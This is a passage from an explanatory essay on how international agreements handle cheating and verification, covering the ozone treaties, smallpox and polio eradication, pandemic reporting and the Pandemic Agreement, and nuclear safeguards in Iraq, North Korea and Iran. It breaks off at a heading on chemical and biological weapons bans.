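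Without the treaty, rich countries would probably still have cut CFCs substantially, but more slowly, and developing countries would probably have cut them much later. The treaty therefore deserves less credit than the simulations imply, but still a great deal.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking CFC-11, but not enough to explain the increase, so someone was most likely making it again.

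The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and found 18 companies whose staff admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. Monitoring stations on South Korean and Japanese islands happened to be downwind of eastern China, and scientists used their readings to trace much of the increase to that region. China inspected its foam industry and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level.

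None of this had appeared in the treaty's official reports, because governments supply the figures and an illegal factory's output isn't included. Air measurements revealed it, since CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. The other members didn't impose trade penalties on China. Exposure and diplomatic pressure seem to have been enough, which is evidence that transparency helps when someone outside the government can check the facts.

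But detection took almost six years. NOAA reports that scientists could trace at least half of the unexpected emissions to their source region, and that gaps in monitoring leave it unclear whether all of them have stopped. If the monitoring stations had been elsewhere, the source might still be unknown. Six years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, so the treaty could still work despite slow detection.

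Members have been reluctant to fix the gaps. At their meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, they discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on terms for host countries. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that potential hosts worried about legal liability and control over their data. Members also disagreed about whether the secretariat should report on illegal sales through online markets. The existing network is shrinking, and the WMO warned in September that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

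### The Kigali Amendment

The treaty helped create a new problem. Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The most common one warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Lundberg and colleagues found that countries used more HFCs as their limits on HCFCs tightened.

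In October 2016, after seven years of talks and a final all-night session, members agreed in Kigali to control HFCs as well. The amendment cuts their production and use in steps, and gives some hot countries more time.

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

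By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all had met their first targets. Worldwide production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Without the amendment, the secretariat projects that yearly HFC emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It expects the agreed cuts to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

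The early compliance figures deserve some caution. China's government says the country's HFC production since 2024 has been a cumulative 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below its limits (Legal Daily, *纪念《〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉基加利修正案》通过十周年暨2026年国际保护臭氧层日纪念大会成功召开*, 2026). China's quotas may have held production down, but such a wide margin also suggests the first limits were loose. Developing countries' baselines include part of their old allowance for HCFCs as well as the HFCs they were using, which left room for growth, so the later cuts will be a harder test.

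The amendment also bans trade in HFCs with countries outside it, but only from 2033. Most countries have joined well before then. They may have wanted to avoid the ban, wanted money from the fund, or come to trust a treaty that had worked before.

At the 2026 meeting, members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. Many delegates thought this was too little for the work ahead, according to EcoPortal.

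The treaty's members made less progress on HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The 2022 assessment found that emissions were as much as eight times larger than expected. Four years later, the amounts countries report still don't match what scientists measure in the air. The Ozone Secretariat says members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking the science panel for more analysis.

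## Goals that fail if one country fails: smallpox, polio and pandemics

Several years of illegal CFC-11 production delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but disease eradication is a weakest-link good, which means that one country's failure is enough to prevent it. In public health, controlling a disease means keeping it rare, eliminating it means ending its spread within a country or region, and eradicating it means ending it everywhere so that vaccination can stop. The WHO can't force a country to do any of these. It has led one successful eradication campaign, against smallpox, and has been trying to eradicate polio since 1988.

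### Why the last country usually gains by finishing

Controlling a disease invites free riding. When a country's neighbours vaccinate more people, fewer infections cross its border, and its government has less reason to vaccinate its own people. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) argues that eradication can be more attractive than control because it lets every country stop vaccinating for good.

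Suppose a disease survives in only one country, where illness and vaccination cost $6 million a year, and eliminating it would cost $100 million once. Economists usually value future money less than present money. If they discount it by 3% a year, saving $6 million every year forever is worth $6 million / 0.03, or $200 million, today. The country would therefore gain $100 million by eliminating the disease, even without counting the benefits to other countries.

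If elimination cost $300 million instead, the country would lose $100 million by paying for it alone. But other countries may be spending $90 million a year on vaccination in case the disease returns, and being able to stop would be worth $3 billion to them. They would gain by covering the last country's loss. Barrett shows in *Global Disease Eradication* that the last country can lose by paying for elimination alone even when eradication is clearly worthwhile for the world. Other countries' success also reduces the infections that reach the last one, so it has less to gain.

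Smallpox was the easier case. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, cite an estimate that the campaign cost India about $17 million a year and that eradication brought it benefits of $150 million a year. India had good reason to get rid of smallpox and decided on its own programme in 1959, a month after the WHO's members voted for eradication, but the programme failed, largely for administrative reasons. China, which was not in the WHO at the time, got rid of the disease without international help.

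### How smallpox ended

The WHO's first director-general proposed eradicating smallpox in 1953. Members thought it unrealistic, and two years later the organisation took on malaria instead. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, revived the smallpox proposal in 1958 at the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis. His was the first Soviet delegation to attend the assembly since the organisation's founding ten years earlier, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*. Members adopted the goal unanimously in 1959 but provided little money. About 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, while smallpox persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa.

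In 1967, when smallpox still killed 1.5–2 million people a year, the WHO began an intensified programme to eradicate it within a decade. The WHO's director-general expected the programme to fail and, according to Cohen (2019) in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, wanted an American to run it so that the Americans would take the blame. The job went to D. A. Henderson of the US Centers for Disease Control.

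At first the WHO asked countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, and later all of them. Such targets can be derived from R, the number of people one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. If a share p of the population is immune, an infected person infects only (1 − p) × R others, and the disease dies out when this number is below 1, which means p must be above 1 − 1/R. For a disease with an R of 5, the threshold is 80%. But the formula assumes that people mix evenly, and smallpox kept spreading among groups that vaccinators had missed, even where overall vaccination rates were high.

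When vaccine ran short in Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege, an American epidemiologist, had teams search for smallpox cases and vaccinate the people around each one, a method that became known as ring vaccination. It worked because smallpox spread slowly enough for a team to isolate a patient and protect the patient's contacts before they could pass it on. Ring vaccination required more searching but far less vaccine than mass vaccination, and the WHO came to recommend it, though many countries resisted the change. In India the programme paid 100 rupees to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak.

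Some teams also used force. An epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh recalled chasing people who ran away and breaking down the doors of those who hid. This was controversial even at the time, and it counts against the campaign's legitimacy.

The United States and the Soviet Union backed the programme during the Cold War, and together gave most of the 407 million vaccine doses that countries donated. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this partly by self-interest, since both countries wanted to stop importing cases. They also wanted to show that détente had practical results, and the United States hoped to repair the damage the Vietnam War had done to its reputation.

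The WHO's own contribution was often mundane. When it first tested vaccine from more than 40 countries, fewer than 10% of the samples were good enough. Its experts wrote production manuals and worked with the laboratories, and by 1976, 96% of batches were acceptable. It also sent epidemiologists and administrators to work in the field. But Henderson thought the WHO's regional offices did more harm than good. One took five months to pass on Uganda's emergency request for vaccine, by which time Henderson's team had heard about the outbreak informally and dealt with it. The South-East Asian office turned down smallpox money because it disagreed with the programme. Henderson sent the money to the office for the Americas, which later refused to give it back when India needed help. Henderson's small team, which could move people and supplies quickly, sometimes by breaking the WHO's rules, seems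 to deserve much of the credit that usually goes to the whole organisation.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Independent experts then spent two years checking that the virus was gone, and the WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold the virus, and some governments stockpile vaccine in case anyone uses it as a weapon.

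The 30 early successes suggest that smallpox would probably have kept declining without the intensified programme. But India had already tried and failed to eliminate it, and the rest of the world would have had to keep vaccinating as long as even one country had smallpox. The WHO's programme therefore probably made a large difference to the final outcome.

### A bargain that almost went unfunded

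The Center for Global Development, a research institute, reports that international donors provided $98 million for the smallpox eradication campaign and the endemic countries provided $200 million. Miller and colleagues estimate the benefits at $1.42 billion a year, mostly from avoided illness and deaths in poor countries and avoided vaccination in rich ones. At a 3% discount rate, a permanent benefit of that size is worth $1.42 billion / 0.03, or about $47 billion, which is 483 times what the donors spent. Barrett calculated a ratio of about 450 to 1 in 2004 from slightly different figures, and wrote in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that it "exceeded 400:1".

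These ratios leave out the $200 million that endemic countries spent. Including it lowers Miller and colleagues' ratio to 159 to 1. Leaving it out makes sense only if those countries would have spent the money on controlling smallpox anyway. Henderson thought most of them would have, and that better management did more for the campaign than extra money. An earlier calculation by Barrett, from the same official history, gave 90 to 1, which is still a return few public projects have matched.

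The United States alone saved about $150 million a year by ending smallpox vaccination, a saving worth around $5 billion, or 50 times the whole cost to donors. It would have saved far more than it spent even if it had paid for the entire programme. Yet over the programme's first seven years, cash donations from all countries totalled less than $200,000 a year. The WHO's members had approved the initial budget by a margin of two votes.

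Barrett gives two reasons for this. The American government may have hoped that other countries would pay, and thought this fair because they would benefit too. The gains were also spread thinly within each country, so although nobody opposed eradication, nobody lobbied hard for it. The failure of the malaria campaign, which cost more than $2 billion, probably made it harder to raise money too. Sweden and other countries eventually made up the shortfall.

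Supporters of the programme got further by appealing to donors' financial self-interest. The United States was spending about $140 million a year to keep smallpox from returning, so the $15 million it gave to rid 20 African countries of the disease equalled about 39 days of that spending. A government weighing its total costs and savings would have seen the benefit at once, but officials usually answer for only one budget, and foreign aid and vaccination savings were in different ones.

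### Why polio is harder

CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the one against smallpox has succeeded. An earlier campaign against yellow fever failed because the virus also lives in monkeys. Neither smallpox nor polio has an animal host, but the two diseases differ in almost every other way that matters to a vaccination campaign.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection | A distinctive rash in everyone infected | Paralysis in about 1 infection in 200, and usually no symptoms |
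| Vaccine | One dose protects for at least 5–10 years and survives heat | Several doses of an oral vaccine that has to stay cold |
| Stopping an outbreak | Vaccinate the people around each patient | Vaccinate whole regions, several times |
| Risk from the vaccine virus | Cannot turn into smallpox | Can regain the ability to paralyse and spread |

In 1988, when the WHO's members voted to eradicate polio, it was paralysing about 1,000 children a day in some 125 countries. By 2003 the figure was under four a day, and in 2021 only six children in the world had wild polio. Cases rose to 99 in 2024, then fell to 52 in 2025. The wild virus has never stopped circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, twice as many as in the whole of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan has had at least 12 cases in 2026,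 according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026), so the two countries' total is at least 54. The campaign has cost more than $20 billion.

Poliovirus is hard to find because it paralyses so few of the people it infects. By the time doctors diagnose one child, about 200 people may have had the virus, so vaccinating around that child comes too late. Miller and colleagues describe two strains that circulated undetected in Sudan, one for more than three years and the other for nearly five, while the country's surveillance appeared to be working well.

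Campaigns therefore have to reach nearly every child, repeatedly. Pakistan's campaign in December 2026 is meant to cover more than 45 million children under five. Missing 2% of them would leave 900,000 without a dose, probably including many who were missed last time. Four of Pakistan's 12 cases were in Bannu, a north-western district where insecurity has kept vaccinators from reaching some children.

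A local authority or an armed group can decide whether the last country finishes eradicating a disease, although game theory treats that country as a single player. In 2003, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano stopped polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio then spread to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special campaigns in an area with over 300 million people. In Pakistan, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in 2011 to look for Osama bin Laden, which deepened distrust of vaccinators. Militants have killed many of them. Outside experts and money could make up for India's weak administration during the smallpox campaign, but they can't get vaccinators into a district that a militia has closed.

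People also carry the virus across borders. Afghan health authorities blame the rise in 2026 on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

Oral polio vaccine can itself cause outbreaks. It contains a weakened live virus, which spreads from vaccinated children to others and usually protects them. Where few people are immune, the virus can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse. In 2016 countries withdrew the part of the vaccine that protected against type 2 polio because the wild form of that type had disappeared. Outbreaks that began with the vaccine virus have since paralysed over 3,000 children. Full eradication means stopping the oral vaccine altogether, which could lead to similar outbreaks on a larger scale.

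Barrett estimated in 2004 that the world would save $1.5 billion a year by ending polio vaccination. Miller and colleagues doubted that health ministers would ever agree to end it, and expected richer countries to keep using an injected vaccine, which contains no live virus. Without those savings, rich countries would get a much smaller financial return from eradication. Caplan and Mamo (2024) warn in *The challenging concept of eradication* that funders, health workers and governments may lose commitment during long eradication campaigns.

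The polio programme has missed its original deadline of 2000 and several later ones, but it has still done a great deal of good. Without it, routine vaccination would have prevented many cases, but probably not in the places where health services were weakest. If funding stopped now, the virus could return to countries that eliminated it decades ago, and much of the gain would be lost.

### Why governments delay bad news

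When a new disease appears, governments may have only days to contain the first outbreak, and the country where it starts may have poor laboratories or reasons to keep quiet. The International Health Regulations are the WHO's binding rules for this situation. They once covered only a few named diseases. China was slow to report SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, in 2002–2003, and two years later the WHO's members rewrote the rules to cover any dangerous outbreak.

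Under the revised rules, a government has 48 hours to assess an unusual event, and 24 more to tell the WHO if it might become an international emergency. It also has to maintain the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect such events. The WHO can ask a government to confirm press reports and other unofficial information. After consulting an expert committee, its director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend measures on travel and trade. The regulations set no penalty for hiding an outbreak or for closing a border against the WHO's advice.

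A government can have good reason to delay reporting an outbreak. Suppose officials find a cluster of cases with a 10% chance of starting a pandemic. If they report it, other countries restrict travel and trade, and the country loses 5 units. If they wait two weeks, they will know whether it was a false alarm. If it wasn't, the country loses the 5 units anyway and another 20 because the outbreak has grown. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 2.5 units, compared with 5 from reporting immediately.

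- Reporting at once costs 5.
- Waiting costs 10% of 25, or 2.5 on average.

So the government waits. If the delay would cost the rest of the world 1,000 units in a real pandemic, its average cost, counting false alarms, is 100. Other countries would therefore gain by paying the government more than 2.5 to report early, whether or not the alarm was false. They could also promise mild restrictions, because the government would do better to report at once if restrictions cost its country less than about 2.2. But once the report arrives, each of the other countries is tempted to close its border anyway.

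This has happened several times. An outbreak of plague in Surat in 1994 cost India well over $1 billion in trade and tourism, by most estimates. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified the omicron variant of COVID-19 and reported it within days. Dozens of countries promptly banned travellers from the region, though the variant had already reached many of them.

### What COVID-19 showed

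The WHO learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and China replied to its request for confirmation three days later. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence in early January, but it did not become public until 11 January. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China.

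An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO in 2021 thought the declaration could have come about a week sooner. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. Faster reporting from China might have saved time, but a warning only helps if governments act on it, and under the regulations they had no reason to act other than their own judgment.

Scientists then developed effective vaccines in under a year, much faster than most experts had expected. Developing a vaccine is a single-best-effort good, and several governments and companies had the means and motive to do it. Sharing the doses was a different kind of problem, because each dose can go to only one person.

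In April 2020 global health organisations set up COVAX to buy vaccines for every country. Rich countries were supposed to buy their doses through it, while donors would pay for poor countries' doses. By the end of the year 190 countries had joined, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* (Ortiz-Millán, 2024). Many rich members had also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, and those contracts took priority.

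| COVAX | Doses |
|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| Delivered by mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the end of 2023, when it closed | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX was slightly short of its original target two years after the deadline, by which time many people had already caught the virus. By the time it raised its money, rich countries had bought up the early supply. It also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections there. Ortiz-Millán reports 2021 vaccination rates of around 75% in high-income countries and 2% in low-income ones. By April 2024, 70.6% of people worldwide had received at least one dose, compared with 32.7% in low-income countries.

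COVAX also shared its vaccines in proportion to population, which critics called unfair because some countries needed them more urgently than others. But many poor countries would have received even less without COVAX. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it, estimates that COVAX doses prevented at least 2.7 million deaths.

Barrett's distinction between control and eradication helps explain why rich countries were much less generous with COVID-19 vaccines than their interest in eradicating smallpox would suggest. The vaccines reduced deaths far more than infections and could not eradicate the virus, so vaccinating a poor country didn't free a rich one from the cost of vaccinating its own people. Writing about measles in 2004, Barrett had described rich countries' funding of disease control elsewhere as essentially aid. Rich countries did have some interest in preventing new variants,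 but their voters wanted doses at home first.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

In response to these failures, the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency. On 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks, they also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. It covers prevention, surveillance, research and the supply of medical products. The text states that the agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, as many opponents had feared it would.

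Its central bargain is an exchange of pathogens for medicines. Vaccine developers need samples of a new virus and its genetic sequence. Poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin, want some assurance that they will receive the resulting products. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, the WHO's members agreed on a similar exchange for influenza.

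Under the new agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. But the agreement leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and negotiators missed their first deadline for it in May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now intend to put it before the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

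Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates in September were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and whom its advisory group should report to. The choice of databases could decide whether the bargain works, because a company that can download a sequence anonymously doesn't need a sample and may never have to sign a contract to share its vaccine. But registration and contracts could slow down researchers during an outbreak. The talks have been calm, and after two more weeks of them in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

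Even a good annex would do little to reduce the incentive to delay a report. The WHO would distribute its share of vaccines according to risk and need, so a country would get much the same doses whether or not it had raised the alarm. In the example, the government that finds a suspicious cluster would still lose 5 units by reporting at once. The agreement could make governments more willing to share samples of a disease that everyone already knows about, which would help vaccine developers but might come weeks too late to contain the outbreak.

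Supply is also uncertain. The 20% applies only to manufacturers that sign up, and the United States, home to several of the largest, left the WHO in January 2026. Even if members adopt the annex in May 2027, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to take effect.

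## Restraint between rivals and the role of inspection: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

A government that hides an outbreak usually wants to protect its trade and would still be glad to see the disease gone, whereas one that secretly builds a banned weapon wants to have it. Arms control therefore depends on mutual restraint. Two rivals may both be richer and safer if neither builds a certain missile, but each would like to be the only one that has it. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can sustain an agreement not to build it if each can see what the other is doing, but armies usually try to keep their activities secret.

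### Inspection and military secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is difficult because inspectors would see more than whether a state is complying. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of cheating can't be the whole reason that arms control is rare, because a state with nothing to hide could let in enough inspectors to prove it, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race.

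Inspections therefore have to be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying, without revealing so much that the inspectors' own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

Suppose a state would gain 6 units by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught. It will keep its promise if the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 3 units to the inspecting state. That state will break the deal if the secrets it learns from inspections are worth more than 3 units.

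| Type of monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of secrets learned at civilian plants | Value of secrets learned at military bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections of a few agreed sites | 60% | 1 | 4 |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 90% | 2 | 8 |

Two rival states could use either satellites or inspectors to check a deal about something made in civilian plants. No deal would work for a weapon kept at military bases, because satellites would miss too many violations and inspectors would learn too much about the bases. If satellites improved enough to catch 60% of cheats, the two states could agree without inspectors.

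Between the world wars, the naval treaties signed in Washington and London limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. Governments never agreed on limits for aircraft, partly because a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Checking compliance would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them because they would have revealed how weak its forces were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

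The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972, after satellites had improved. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but not the smaller, mobile ones that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned in 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections but protected the most sensitive installations. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

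Coe and Vaynman's three main cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is clearly common. Showing that the problem was decisive is harder. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and his wish to spend less on weapons might have produced a treaty even under different inspection rules.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

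In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It recognised the five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promised to forgo the bomb and accept inspection, and in return the five were to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament.

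Many countries without nuclear weapons thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. But these countries also stood to gain, because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same, and inspectors can check that they have. No inspectors check whether the nuclear powers are keeping their own promise to disarm, which has no deadline.

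### How safeguards work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), among others, takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. The agency calls its checks safeguards. Under a standard agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency first compares those declarations with everything else it knows about the country.

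The basic method resembles an audit. If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg, it should have 210 kg left. Inspectors count containers and fuel rods, measure their contents and compare the results with the plant's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If they find 209 kg, someone may have taken a kilogram, or the measurements may be off. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, so a gap of 1 kg is not alarming by itself.

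Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and seal containers. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

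Nuclear inspections are meant to deter states through early detection, so speed matters. IAEA training material sets targets that roughly match the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into a bomb. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

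None of this helps much if a government builds a plant without declaring it. Iraq, an NPT member, did so in the 1980s, and some of the undeclared work took place at a complex inspectors were visiting. The inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to add to its existing safeguards agreement. The state then reports on more of its nuclear activities, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples, such as uranium particles from a wall, that can show what a laboratory has been doing.

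An Additional Protocol can let the IAEA conclude more about a state's nuclear material. In 2024, 137 states with standard agreements also had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The states that most need watching can decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran has done.

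### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. There are now nine. South Africa built six bombs outside the NPT, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. No other state has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*.

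Kennedy's figure is a poor counterfactual, though. He was warning of what could happen if governments did nothing, and many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to.

American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for nuclear weapons of their own. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to end secret weapons programmes. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, when its government decided that a bomb would cost a lot and do little for its security. Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear rivalry as both returned to democracy, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. They joined the NPT only later, so their restraint began without the treaty, although it still relied on inspection.

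Researchers have tried to separate these causes statistically. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies found less proliferation among treaty members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt in 2016, comparing members with similar non-members. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member.

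An unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to explain all of this large difference, but one may well exist. Researchers can't easily distinguish members that never wanted a bomb from those that inspections held back, since a government that wants one has good reason to hide it. CSIS suggests that statistics may never settle the question.

The treaty and outside pressure may also have worked together. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to stop its weapons programme and Canada was selling it a reactor. Without the treaty, the two countries could still have demanded a promise not to build weapons, but they would have had to write the rules and find inspectors themselves. The treaty probably stopped some countries from building bombs, though it would have stopped far fewer without the superpowers' support.

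### Detection and enforcement in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* notes that an arms agreement depends on detecting a serious violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. Even if inspectors caught 90% of cheats, but other states punished only 20% of those caught, a cheat would face an 18% chance of punishment. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

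In Iraq, detection failed before 1991, and the inspections that followed could not reassure the United States. Even with broad powers, UN inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits to presidential palaces and to its Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but the United States found none after invading in 2003.

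Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened up safely, which seems too confident. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and the IAEA reported the following March that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, so probably no inspection would have satisfied its leaders while Saddam remained in power.

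North Korea is a much clearer case of detection without effective enforcement. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council the next year, over a decade before the country's first nuclear test. But China opposed harsh sanctions, and a military attack could have led to a war that devastated Seoul. The United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in 1994, but it broke down eight years later. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009, and outsiders now have to rely on satellite images, earthquake sensors and traces of radioactive gas, as Georgia Tech explains.

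Enforcement against Iran worked for a while. In 2006 the IAEA reported the country to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. All five permanent members backed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. The threat of punishment gives a state a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to end the punishment.

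By June 2025 Iran had over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, most of it at a purity of about 60%. The IAEA assumes 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, so this was enough for about nine bombs if Iran enriched it further (400 × 0.6 / 25 = 9.6, before losses). The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations that month, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Inspectors stopped work in Iran when Israel's attacks began, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

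Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones, so the agency can't verify what has happened to the material there. Bombing the sites destroyed equipment, but it left inspectors unable to see most of what they could see before. The attacks may also discourage other governments from declaring nuclear sites that they expect an enemy to bomb.

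The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any penalty, so the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was impossible. Iran had by then been at war with the United States and Israel for more than six months, according to Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic deal. In June, the head of the IAEA had said that an Iranian pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to AFP's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

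Russia and China have also weakened the council's monitoring. They vetoed the mandate of its expert panel on Iran in September 2026, according to a British statement that Newsroom America summarised. Russia ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024.

### Two bans, one with inspectors

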